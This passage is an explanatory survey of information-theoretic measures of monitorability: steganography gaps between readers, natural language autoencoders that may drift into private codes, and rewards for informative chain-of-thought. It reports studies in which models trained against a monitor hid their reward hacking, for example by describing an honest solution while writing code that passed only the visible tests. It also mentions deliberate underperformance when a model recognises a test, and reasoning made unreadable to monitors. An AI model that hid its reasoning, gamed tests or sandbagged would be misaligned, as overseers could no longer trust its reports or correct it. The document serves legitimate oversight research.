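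In their notation, X is what the reader already has, such as a question, and Z is the message. A decoder d outputs a response c, which can be an answer or an action instead of a probability distribution. The utility u(y,c) is the value of that response when the true target is y. For a decoder family V, the best expected utilities without and with the message are

U_V(Y|X) = sup E[u(Y, d[X])]

U_V(Y|X,Z) = sup E[u(Y, d[X,Z])],

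where sup stands for the highest value that decoders in V can reach or approach. Generalised V-information is the difference:

I^u_V(Z→Y|X) = U_V(Y|X,Z) − U_V(Y|X).

If the response is a forecast and u is the logarithm of the probability given to the true value, this is ordinary V-information conditional on X. If u is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this is the increase in accuracy.

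Whether a code helps a reader can depend on the choice of utility. Suppose the reader of the eight-word code always names the dictionary meaning, and utility is accuracy. Without the message, a guess is right 12.5% of the time. The dictionary code raises this to 100%, and a code in which no word has its dictionary meaning lowers it to 0%. On average, a random code gives one word its dictionary meaning, so the reader is still right 12.5% of the time. Under log loss, the same reader lost 2.83 bits with a random code, because log loss, unlike accuracy, penalises mistakes more when the reader is more confident.

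Some information has no effect on decisions. Suppose missing an urgent delivery is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so a porter should act when the probability of urgency exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. If a message changes this probability from 2% to either 0% or 4%, it removes about a seventh of the uncertainty, but the porter does nothing in either case, so the generalised V-information is zero.

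Changing the utility u does not fix a badly chosen decoder family V. If the decoders in V can undo a re-encoding of Z, the re-encoding leaves the best achievable utility unchanged for every u, by the same argument as for log loss.

### The gap between two readers

Anwar and colleagues use generalised V-information to compare two readers of the same message. Their aim is to detect steganography, the hiding of information in an innocent-looking text. One decoder family, the Receiver, may know how to read the hidden content. The other, the Sentinel, is a trusted reader of similar ability who does not. The gap between them is

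Δ = I_rec − I_sen,

where each term is the generalised V-information of the message for that family. The gap has the units of the utility, such as percentage points of accuracy. Dividing it by I_rec gives a normalised version, 1 − I_sen/I_rec. When both I_rec and the gap are positive, this is the fraction of the Receiver's usable information that the Sentinel cannot use.

Suppose the utility is log loss, the Receiver has learned the robot's code, and the Sentinel has only the dictionary. For the dictionary code, the gap is 3 − 2.90 = 0.10 bits, or 3% of the Receiver's information. For a code in which no word keeps its dictionary meaning, the gap is 3 bits, or 100%, provided the Sentinel ignores the message. If the Sentinel trusts the dictionary instead, the gap is 6.64 bits and the normalised gap is 2.21. This exceeds the maximum of 1 given by Anwar and colleagues, which holds only if the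 message never leaves the Sentinel worse off.

To measure the gap, an auditor needs a task with known answers, and this task determines the target, the context and the utility. A message may have no gap for one task and a large one for another, so Anwar and colleagues suggest using several tasks that correspond to specific threats. The auditor must also be able to intercept the message, show it to each reader separately, and evaluate their responses in a controlled setting without irreversible consequences. The message's effects must also appear within the test, because the method would miss information that a system uses only later.

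Measuring the gap accurately also requires both readers to perform at their best. Anwar and colleagues try to achieve this by prompting, which may not bring out a model's full ability. Underestimating the Sentinel makes the gap too large, and underestimating the Receiver makes it too small. A Receiver that recognises the test might also perform badly on purpose. Anwar and colleagues suggest fine-tuning as one way to improve the estimates, but this is risky if the Sentinel stands for a person. Fine-tuning the Sentinel on messages labelled with their true meanings could teach it the code, and the gap would then disappear even though people could read no more than before.

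A small gap does not establish readability, because the gap is also zero when neither reader learns anything from a message. A negative gap can reflect different starting points. If a message raises the Receiver's accuracy from 90% to 95% and the Sentinel's from 50% to 90%, the gap is −35 points, even though the Receiver is still more accurate. An auditor therefore needs the Sentinel's gain as well as the gap.

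A positive gap may only mean that the Sentinel is less capable, so it isn't evidence that anyone hid anything. Anwar and colleagues recommend repeating the measurement with Sentinels of different abilities. If the gap persists with capable ones, the case for hidden content is stronger. Whether the information was hidden matters less for readability than for detecting deception, because people miss it either way.

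For human oversight, Anwar and colleagues propose using human auditors, or models that approximate human comprehension, as the Sentinel. The gap would then measure decision-relevant information that people cannot use. Before a model's score could replace human scores, the model would need to be tested on the same audit task against people with the intended expertise, time and aids.

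## What happens when text is trained to carry information?

Research on agents that earn rewards for communicating suggests that using words may not prevent private codes, even though readers already know what the words mean. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) had two artificial agents exchange messages to solve a shared task. Most of the agents' invented languages earned almost perfect rewards, but they were "decidedly not interpretable or compositional" (in a compositional language, the meaning of a message depends on the meanings of its parts). The languages became more like human ones as the team placed more restrictions on how the agents could communicate.

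Agents that start out with a human language can move away from it during training, which researchers call language drift. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking* (2017) reports drift in agents that talk to each other to identify objects in images. Changing the reward made the dialogue easier to interpret, but drift remained the method's main problem. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) studies drift in a translation game with an intermediate language, where the agents earned rewards only for communicating successfully. Adding a reward for text to which a language model assigned high probability reduced the drift somewhat, but the text still lost its intended meaning. Also tying the text to images preserved syntax and meaning best.

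### Turning activations into text

In May 2026, Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder, a method for putting a language model's activations into words (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). An autoencoder compresses its input into a code and rebuilds the input from that code. Here the input is an activation vector and the code is a short English text.

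The method uses two modified copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h at a point in its prompt where a word's vector would normally go, and writes an explanation z of a few short paragraphs. The other copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads z and outputs a vector ĥ. Training minimises the average squared error

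L = E‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the explanations as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbaliser uses reinforcement learning because it affects the error only through the words it samples. Its basic reward is the negative of the reconstruction error. Both copies train at the same time, while the model under study stays fixed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average activation.

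### A lower bound with a co-trained decoder

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't describe this as maximising mutual information, but the reconstruction loss corresponds to a variational lower bound. They scale every activation to length 1, so activations are points on a sphere. If ĥ also has length 1, then

‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 − 2 h·ĥ,

and the error depends only on the angle between the two vectors. Now let the reconstructor's output stand for a probability distribution on the sphere, with density

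q(h|z) = C e^(κ h·ĥ).

The density is highest at ĥ and falls with distance from it. The constant κ sets how quickly it falls, and C makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and averaging gives

E[ln q(h|z)] = ln C + κ − (κ/2) L.

Adding the entropy of the activations turns this into Barber and Agakov's lower bound on the mutual information between activation and text. That entropy is fixed because the model under study is frozen, so for any fixed κ, lowering the reconstruction error raises the bound.

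The reconstructor is co-trained, so it can learn to decode explanations written in a private code, and the objective does not favour ordinary English over such a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires an explanation to be readable, "or even to bear any semantic relation" to the activation's content.

The fraction of variance explained is the R² of the reconstructor's forecasts. When the decoders forecast with a fixed variance, R² is a normalised form of V-information. It therefore measures the information that the reconstructor can use, which may differ from what a person can use.

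### What keeps the text readable

Readability comes from the starting point and from a penalty for moving away from it. Before reinforcement learning, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tune both copies on descriptions written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They prompt Opus to describe the features a language model would use to predict what comes after each snippet of text. They concede that this prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. Opus receives only the text, not the activation, so its descriptions are guesses about what the activation contains.

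After this warm start, the autoencoders typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. In early experiments without the warm start, the text in some runs became garbled even as the variance explained increased, so it had become the kind of private code that the objective allows.

The penalty is a KL divergence. As Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain, it compares the verbaliser's current word probabilities with those it had after the warm start. Its effect is easiest to see with the reconstructor held fixed. If r(h,z) is the reward for an explanation and λ the weight of the penalty, the best verbaliser has probabilities

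p(z|h) ∝ p₀(z|h) e^(r(h,z)/λ),

where p₀ is the verbaliser after the warm start. Training multiplies each text's initial probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. If garbled text starts out a million times less likely than a readable explanation, it needs a reward advantage of about 13.8λ to become equally likely. The penalty therefore discourages private codes, but it does not rule them out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough optimisation would probably produce one, though they haven't seen this happen in runs with the warm start.

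The same formula shows that the penalty cannot raise the odds of a true explanation over a false one that reconstructs the activation equally well. Both probabilities grow by the same factor, so the odds between them remain those set by the warm start. The language-model reward in the translation game had a similar weakness, because it favoured text that resembled the language regardless of what the text meant.

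Writing quality declined steadily during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't find this surprising, because nothing in the reward favours good writing. Their choice to base the reward on the logarithm of the error, rather than the error itself, may have made the decline worse. In informal tests without the logarithm, the writing was substantially better and more coherent at the same fraction of variance explained, but training was slower and one group of evaluation scores was slightly lower.

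### Paraphrase tests

A private code might depend on details of wording that carry no meaning for a person. To look for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, translating them into French or reordering their bullet points reduced the variance explained only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Rewriting the explanations to be coherent, or compressing them to two or three sentences, caused a substantial drop. Those changes also delete claims, so the team does not count the larger drops as clear evidence of hidden content.

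*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports similar results for a publicly released autoencoder trained on the open model Qwen2.5-7B. A different model rewrote 60 explanations without changing their meaning. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the angle between it and the reconstruction from another conversation's explanation. Shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%. Denamganaï takes this as a sign that any shared convention lies in word order, but word order also carries meaning in ordinary English. About 5% of the rewrites moved the reconstruction by more than 25% of that angle, and a reader cannot tell which ones from the text.

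These tests are good evidence that the reconstructor does not depend on exact wording. They don't show that it gives the words their ordinary meanings, because a code made of false statements can survive any paraphrase that preserves their meaning. If a reconstructor had learned the rule by which the hospital robot names wrong rooms, it could still infer that the robot is going to the pharmacy after "radiology" was translated into French.

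An experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 provides better evidence that words in the explanations keep their ordinary meaning. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always chose an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation of one activation to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector, so the reconstructor seems to give "penalty" something like its usual meaning. But the effect was fragile, and they could not reproduce the set-up on Anthropic's public interface.

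### False claims that help reconstruction

Many of the explanations' claims are false. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, an explanation named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check such claims against the input. They found a substantial rate of false claims that stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about general themes were more often correct than claims about details, and claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more often correct than claims that appeared once. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

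If the reconstructor could distinguish true claims from false ones, training would presumably reduce the false ones. To test this, the team deleted single claims from explanations and measured the change in error. Deleting a true claim raised the error more on average than deleting a false one. But among false claims, deleting one related to the text raised the error more than deleting an unrelated one, though both patterns were noisy.

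Šekrst and Geld argue that these results reflect closeness rather than truth. On their account, the reconstructor only needs a text that singles out the right activation. A false claim about a similar subject moves the reconstruction towards the right region, which raises the reward even though the claim is false. True claims help more because they are, on average, closer to the subject. This also explains why more training did not reduce the false claims. Their argument is philosophical and adds no new experiment, but it fits the measured order, in which true claims contribute most, related false claims less and unrelated false claims least.

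### Starting from false descriptions

Denamganaï summarises an August 2026 experiment in which Zhang and Turner tested how much the result depends on the warm start. They trained one autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way, and another that started from deliberately false descriptions. For example, Claude wrote of an advertisement about a Latin American textile workshop that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations into claims and scored how plausible each claim was, given the input text.

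| | Usual descriptions | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained when the reconstructor reads Claude's descriptions | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reconstructed their inputs almost equally well, as measured by variance explained, but one produced about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning also cut the ordinary autoencoder's share of plausible claims by nearly two thirds.

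Two gentler changes to the warm start had little lasting effect. Zhang and Turner first ended every description with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and reinforcement learning removed it from all explanations within 100 steps. They then asked Claude to express a love of Carthage in its descriptions. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of explanations still mentioned the city. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, so words that were the same for every activation took up space that could have held words that reduced the error. Training can still preserve a false claim if it varies with the activation in a way that helps reduce the error.

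Zhang and Turner suggest two ways in which mostly false text could support good reconstruction. One is that a few true details provide nearly all the information needed. Claude almost always quoted the end of the input correctly, even when told to describe the input falsely, and both autoencoders learned to do the same. For a passage that broke off in the middle of "exercise", both explanations correctly gave the last fragment as "exer" but got most of the rest wrong.

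The warm-start prompt requires a final paragraph about the end of the text. Lin and Chanin (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that the released autoencoders write three paragraphs, the last of which is about the token itself. In earlier work, removing this paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing both of the others barely affected it. When Zhang and Turner trained an autoencoder on the last paragraph alone, it explained 0.67 of the variance, close to the full version's 0.70.

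Their other explanation is that the false claims carry information. Claude may invent different falsehoods for different kinds of text, in a pattern that the reconstructor can learn. The falsehoods would then be a private code in fluent English, like the robot's wrong room names. For example, an explanation that describes an exercise blog as a book about exercise is wrong but still identifies the subject.

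The evidence favours the first explanation but does not exclude the second. The last paragraph also contains false claims, and an autoencoder trained on that paragraph alone can learn to put more information into it. Deleting only the quoted token would be a more direct test. If the first explanation is correct, most of the text has little effect on the reconstruction, so a good reconstruction is little evidence for the claims in that text. If the second is correct, that text does affect the reconstruction but would mislead a person who believed it.

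An informal follow-up started the verbaliser on the last 64 tokens of the input instead of a description. After reinforcement learning, it also explained 0.67 of the variance. Its explanations read like loose imitations of the original passages, often with the right tone or subject but the wrong details. The run was quick and little checked, but it adds to the evidence that very different kinds of text can meet the same objective.

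All of these runs used a small, fairly old model and 20,000 training documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's configuration for the same model. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was correct much more often, in about 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details, even though it explained only 0.61 of the variance. The comparison is rough because the models and graders differ. Denamganaï also notes that Zhang and Turner do not address whether a language model is a valid judge of plausibility. But the difference between the two Qwen autoencoders does not depend on the comparison with Anthropic's models, and an overly strict grader alone would be unlikely to produce it. It is unknown whether a larger model would show the same difference.

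### Telling activations apart and describing them correctly

Denamganaï tested how strongly reconstruction favours true claims. He compared explanations of activations from 40 conversations with explanations of activations from other conversations. The matching explanation gave a reconstruction closer to the true activation in all 320 comparisons. He then compared each explanation with versions that changed a single claim, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original gave the closer reconstruction only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, so the result is compatible with chance.

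A harmless change of wording can reduce the verbaliser's reward more than a false claim does. Altering one claim in an explanation increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by 0.06 degrees on average. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, and an explanation of another conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

The reconstructor's score need not be an upper limit on what a human monitor could achieve, because a person and the reconstructor use text differently. For example, the difference between "trademark" and "copyright" is obvious to a lawyer but hardly changes the reconstruction. Denamganaï does treat the score as an upper limit, describing the reconstructor as a "maximally-sympathetic" stand-in for the monitor, but adds the qualification that a reader with less computing power than the reconstructor could in principle get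 more from the explanation than from the activation itself.

The test also assumes that the original explanation is true. Many explanations contain false claims, so some comparisons may have been between two false statements, which would pull the score towards 50%. The result is better evidence about the training signal than about human readers. Training on reconstruction rewards the verbaliser very little for getting any single claim right.

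Denamganaï cites an earlier result with the same pattern. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that his explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. He took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good.

### What readers can still learn

Although the objective doesn't require it, the explanations contain information that readers can use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this in five settings where they could anticipate what an activation would encode. Scores improved during training in all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

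The explanations also helped in an auditing game, in which an automated investigator had to discover the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. The investigator had no access to the training data that had given the model its motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the explanations and less than 3% of the time without them.

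A common objection to these methods is that the verbaliser may only be reconstructing the text the model has just read. Denamganaï reports Anurin's finding that released autoencoders act largely as summarisers of their input. Anurin also found that another model's reconstructor can still use one model's explanations, with some loss of accuracy. This is further evidence against a code private to one verbaliser and its reconstructor, but a plausible summary of the input would transfer in the same way.

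A harder test uses models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalisers to twelve such models, and the explanations named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and put the difference into words, which revealed the secret word for most of the models they tested. Copying the input cannot explain these results if the word never appears in it, though a verbaliser might sometimes guess the word from the hints.

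People can check such a word by comparing it with the one the researchers chose, but they usually have no such answer for a model's real motives. Anthropic recommends reading explanations for themes rather than individual claims, and confirming anything important with other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is hardest to follow where the explanations would matter most. For ordinary behaviour, researchers can check a claim by altering activations or inspecting training data. For a hidden goal that nobody planted, they may have no evidence beyond the explanation itself, however fluent it is.

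## What happens when reasoning is rewarded for being informative about the answer?

People can check a chain of thought against the visible answer that follows it. A developer could therefore reward a model for writing reasoning that makes its answer easier to predict. Anwar and colleagues tried this in their paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, published in February 2026 and revised in October. Their work is the most direct test so far of mutual information as a reward for readable reasoning.

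### How much a monitor can gain

X is the prompt, Z the chain of thought, O the answer and Y the monitored property. If the answer is a program, Y might be whether the program cheats on its tests. Anwar and colleagues assume that Y depends only on the prompt and the answer. This assumption excludes properties of the model itself, such as whether it has detected that it is being evaluated, and any part of its private state that does not show in the answer.

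A monitor can often guess Y from the prompt alone, so every quantity here is conditional on X. I(O;Z|X) is the average reduction in uncertainty about the answer from reading the chain of thought, for someone who has already read the prompt. The monitor's gain, δ, is the accuracy of an ideal monitor that reads both, minus the accuracy of an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt. Measuring information in nats, Anwar and colleagues prove that

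0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X)).

Reading Z changes the monitor's probabilities for Y. The increases and decreases must balance, so no single probability can change by more than half the total change, and the monitor's accuracy cannot rise by more than that half. By Pinsker's inequality, the total change is at most the square root of twice the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. The average of this divergence is I(Y;Z|X), and because the square root is a concave function, the average total change is at most √(2I(Y;Z|X)). If I(Y;Z|X) is 0.02 nats, this limit is 0.2, so accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points.

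Fano's inequality gives the minimum information needed to predict a property with a given accuracy. For a property that holds half the time, 70% accuracy requires at least 0.12 bits, 90% requires 0.53 and 99% requires 0.92.

The reward uses I(O;Z|X) because nobody needs to choose a property Y or label any examples to calculate it. The two quantities are related by

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|X,Y).

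The last term is information about the answer that has no bearing on the property. Neither term can be negative, so the monitor gains nothing if I(O;Z|X) is zero. It can also gain nothing when I(O;Z|X) is large, if all the information is in the last term.

Suppose the hospital robot now writes a line of reasoning before it drives to one of eight equally likely rooms. Each of the hospital's four wings has two of these rooms, one of which is off limits. The monitor has to determine whether the robot is going to an off-limits room.

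| What the reasoning states | I(O;Z\|X), bits | I(Y;Z\|X), bits | Ideal monitor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Whether the room is off limits | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| The wing | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| The room | 3 | 1 | 100% |

If training moves the robot from stating whether the room is off limits to stating the wing, the information about the answer doubles, but the monitor loses all its information about whether the room is off limits. The reward must reach its maximum of 3 bits to guarantee that the monitor can succeed.

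Anwar and colleagues prove that if training only adds to the old reasoning, an ideal monitor predicts every property at least as well as before, as measured by log loss, and at least one yes-or-no property better. They acknowledge that real training can delete information while adding more, and that the additions may be hard for a real monitor to read.

### Misreading the reasoning and misjudging the answer

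*Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It*, an earlier workshop version of the paper, gives two conditions for successful monitoring: the chain of thought must contain enough information about the property, and the monitor must be able to extract it. The later version splits the shortfall of a real monitor into two errors. It treats the monitor as predicting the answer from the reasoning, with probabilities q(o|x,z), and then judging whether that answer has the property, with probabilities v(y|x,o). Write π for the model's true answer probabilities and g for the correct judgement. The real monitor's accuracy falls short of the ideal monitor's by at most √(2ε), where

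ε ≤ E[KL(π(o|x,z) ‖ q(o|x,z))] + E[KL(g(y|x,o) ‖ v(y|x,o))].

The first term, the information gap, measures the loss from misreading the reasoning. The second, the elicitation error, measures the loss from misjudging the answer. There is an information gap if the robot writes that it is going to "the old theatre", meaning a disused operating theatre, and a new porter expects it at the lecture hall. A porter who knows which room the robot means, but not that it is off limits, makes an elicitation error. The sum is an upper limit because a porter who expects the wrong room may still be right about whether the robot's destination is off limits.

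The information gap is the KL term from the variational lower bound, with the monitor as the decoder q. I(O;Z|X) does not depend on q, so maximising it creates no incentive to reduce the information gap.

Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current language models, which have limited ability to hide reasoning in their text. They cite monitors that were distracted by misleading rationalisations or hijacked by instructions planted in what they read. If a model does hide its reasoning, the information gap can become the larger problem. Using the model as its own monitor removes the information gap, because q then equals π. But a person relying on such a monitor must trust its verdict and still can't read the reasoning any better than before.

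For an ideal monitor, the chain of thought would never be more useful than the answer, because the answer determines Y. Anwar and colleagues use V-information to explain why it might be more useful for a limited monitor. The reasoning may spell out a feature that is present in the answer but hard to extract from it, such as the purpose of a convoluted piece of code.

### The reward

Models in this kind of training already write several responses to each prompt, here 16, and learn from how the rewards compare. For a response with reasoning zᵢ and answer oᵢ, the estimate is

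Îᵢ = ln π(oᵢ|x,zᵢ) − ln [(1/16) Σₖ π(oᵢ|x,zₖ)].

The model computes the probability of the answer given the reasoning that produced it, and the average probability of the same answer over all 16 chains of thought. The log of the ratio of the first to the second is a form of InfoNCE that uses the model's own probabilities as the critic, so its average cannot exceed ln 16, about 2.77 nats.

Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning and 0.05 given each of the other fifteen texts. The average over all 16 texts is about 0.097, and the estimate is 2.11 nats. If all 16 texts give the answer a probability of 0.8, the estimate is zero. A model that always reaches the same answer therefore gets no reward, however clearly it explains itself, because there was no uncertainty about the answer for the reasoning to remove.

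Anwar and colleagues divide the estimate by the length of the answer, multiply the result by a constant a, cap it at a constant b and add it to the other rewards.

### Three tasks with a way to cheat

Each of the three main tasks has a flaw that lets a model hack it, which means earning the task reward without solving the problem. In MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, the model sees two tests and earns the task reward for passing them, while a third test stays hidden. In BigMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the checker accepts any negative number as well as the correct answer. In Lean4, the model translates mathematical statements into a formal language and earns the reward for any output that compiles, even a trivial one.

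The models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They had help finding the flaws in two tasks, through some initial training on cheating programs for MBPP and hints in the prompt for BigMath. Another Qwen2.5 model, the monitor, read the prompt and the chain of thought. Anwar and colleagues compared training on the task reward alone, on the task reward plus a reward for reasoning that the monitor did not flag, and on both of those plus the information reward. GPT-5.4-mini graded the final models' reasoning from 0 to 4 on the scales for coverage and legibility.

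| Task | Rewards | Information estimate (nats) | Hacking | Monitor accuracy | Coverage | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Task | 0.002 | 96% | 92% | 0.81 | 4.00 |
| MBPP | Task, monitor | 0.004 | 72% | 28% | 1.67 | 4.00 |
| MBPP | Task, monitor, information | 0.030 | 12% | 89% | 2.60 | 3.99 |
| BigMath | Task | −0.116 | 99% | 32% | 2.13 | 3.97 |
| BigMath | Task, monitor | −0.160 | 97% | 6% | 3.27 | 3.95 |
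| BigMath | Task, monitor, information | 0.069 | 1% | 94% | 3.33 | 3.95 |
| Lean4 | Task | 0.019 | 85% | 16% | 0.98 | 4.00 |
| Lean4 | Task, monitor | 0.023 | 98% | 1% | 0.97 | 4.00 |
| Lean4 | Task, monitor, information | 0.059 | 26% | 51% | 2.47 | 4.00 |

Rewarding a model for reasoning that passes the monitor taught it to hide its cheating. On MBPP, the model hacked less for about 400 steps, then learned to describe a general solution while writing a program that only handled the visible tests. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, had reported the same effect under strong training against a monitor.

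On BigMath and Lean4, the reasoning became misleading even without that pressure. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found this independently with three other models and three other tasks. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the reward favoured exceeding it. The models wrote up to three times the limit while reasoning mainly about staying within it. Across all the tasks, the monitor flagged only 18% of the responses that hacked the reward. Yan and Hewitt suggest that models reason about what the prompt asks for while learning to produce what the reward favours. Other studies disagree about how often this happens, and *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier results on reinforcement learning and monitorability as inconsistent.

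Adding the information reward greatly reduced hacking on all three tasks. A model that describes an honest solution and then cheats earns little from this reward, because its reasoning does not predict its answer. It can fix the mismatch by solving the problem or by admitting that it will cheat, but if it admits this, it loses the monitor's reward. On MBPP, 71% of the final programs passed all three tests, compared with 78% for a model trained on the true reward, which checks the hidden test too. On BigMath, the figures were 19% and 24%, and on Lean4 they were 23% and 34%.

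### What the monitor accuracy measures

Much of the monitor's high accuracy comes from the fall in hacking. A monitor that never flagged hacking would have been right about 88% of the time on the final MBPP model, 99% on BigMath and 74% on Lean4. The real monitor scored 89%, 94% and 51%. Its accuracy was also high on MBPP under the task reward alone, where the model hacked 96% of the time, mostly openly. These figures are therefore good evidence that the models hacked less, but they only weakly support the claim that reading the reasoning helped the monitor.

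The information estimate does not reliably indicate monitorability either. On Lean4, Anwar and colleagues also trained one model on the true reward and another on an "oracle" reward, which used correct labels to reward reasoning whenever the monitor judged it correctly. These two models and the two trained without the information reward all had estimates between 0.018 and 0.023 nats, yet monitor accuracy ranged from 1% to 81%. The information reward roughly tripled the estimate, but monitor accuracy was 51%, compared with 81% for the oracle reward. On MBPP and BigMath, the information reward came close to the oracle's accuracy without using labels.

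During training with the monitor reward, the estimate and the monitor's accuracy fell together, with rank correlations of 0.93 on MBPP and 0.87 on BigMath. After the information reward was added, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.04. Anwar and colleagues see this as a sign that the reward keeps reasoning informative under pressure from the monitor. It also means that, once training optimises the estimate, a rise in it is weak evidence that the monitor has become more accurate.

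The negative estimates on BigMath cannot be amounts of information. If a model scored its answers with exactly the probabilities it used to sample them, the expected estimate could not fall below zero. The models sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely words more common, and this may explain the negative estimates.

### Fuller reasoning that was already legible

The coverage scores are better evidence that the reward improved the reasoning. Higher coverage means the text included more of the steps needed to reach the answer. On MBPP, coverage rose from 0.81 with the task reward to 1.67 with the monitor reward and 2.60 with the information reward. On Lean4, only the information reward raised coverage.

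Legibility was at least 3.94 out of 4 in every run, including those where the models deceived the monitor almost every time. The Qwen models wrote ordinary language before this training began, and they continued to do so under all three combinations of rewards. The experiments therefore show that models can keep a readable style under this reward, but not that the reward can produce one.

Misleading reasoning can also score high on coverage and legibility. On BigMath, the model under monitor pressure hacked 97% of the time, and the monitor was right only 6% of the time. The model still scored 3.27 for coverage and 3.95 for legibility, almost the same as the model with the information reward. Neither scale is meant to catch an answer that contradicts the reasoning.

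Even reasoning that predicts the answer well may have played little part in producing it. Anwar and colleagues point out that a justification written after the model has settled on an answer would also have positive mutual information with that answer. On MBPP, an untrained 7B model solved 69.4% of the problems with a chain of thought and 68.4% without one, so the text added little to its accuracy. The reward can make such reasoning describe the program better without revealing any more about how the model arrived at it.

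### Copying the answer

The simplest way to make an answer predictable is to write it in the reasoning. The information reward did not make this more common on MBPP or BigMath. On Lean4, 53% of the chains of thought under the information reward contained the complete answer word for word, compared with none under the true reward. The chains were also about five times as long as those under the true reward.

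Anwar and colleagues interpret these copies as drafts. The copied text typically began 58% of the way through the reasoning and ended at 78%, and the model corrected itself in 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.5% under the true reward. Deleting all copied passages left the monitor's accuracy almost unchanged, at 51.6%. The monitor therefore did not depend on the copies, but the reward may still have encouraged them. A draft in formal code is no easier to read than the final answer, so it adds to the information in the reasoning without helping a person who cannot read the code.

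To see whether a more capable model would exploit the reward deliberately, they trained GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They used a standard prompt in one group of runs. In a second group, they told the model that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, and in a third, they explained the estimator and how to exploit it.

| | Standard prompt | Told what earns reward | Told how to exploit it |
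|---|---|---|---|
| Information estimate (nats) | 0.051 | 0.064 | 0.058 |
| Reasoning with two or more copies of the answer | 3.8% | 55.1% | 26.0% |
| Explicit attempts to exploit the reward | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Coverage | 3.81 | 3.52 | 3.81 |
| Correct answers | 81.6% | 91.3% | 90.0% |

Anwar and colleagues conclude that gaming was rare and made no meaningful difference to the estimate. They argue that the reward is hard to exploit because repeating an answer does not help if the other chains of thought lead to the same answer. To exploit it, the model would have to produce varied answers, each predictable only from its own reasoning. They found no sign that its answers became more varied.

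The results are less reassuring about copying. Telling the model what earned the reward made repeated copies about fourteen times as common, raised the estimate by a quarter and lowered coverage. The count of explicit attempts may also be too low, because the judge had to find the intention in the model's reasoning and would probably not have counted a model that repeated its answer without saying why.

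When the cap on the reward was high, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP often stopped writing working code and produced degenerate responses that scored well on the estimate. The reward did not reliably prevent hacking when the cap was low. The best settings varied between models, with the slope a ranging from 3 to 100 in the runs that Anwar and colleagues highlight.

### Reasoning that only the model can use

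A further experiment put the rewards in direct conflict. The models solved simple equations with one unknown and received more reward if the monitor, after reading their reasoning, predicted that they would fail. To get both rewards, a model had to reason well enough to find the answer, but in a way the monitor couldn't follow.

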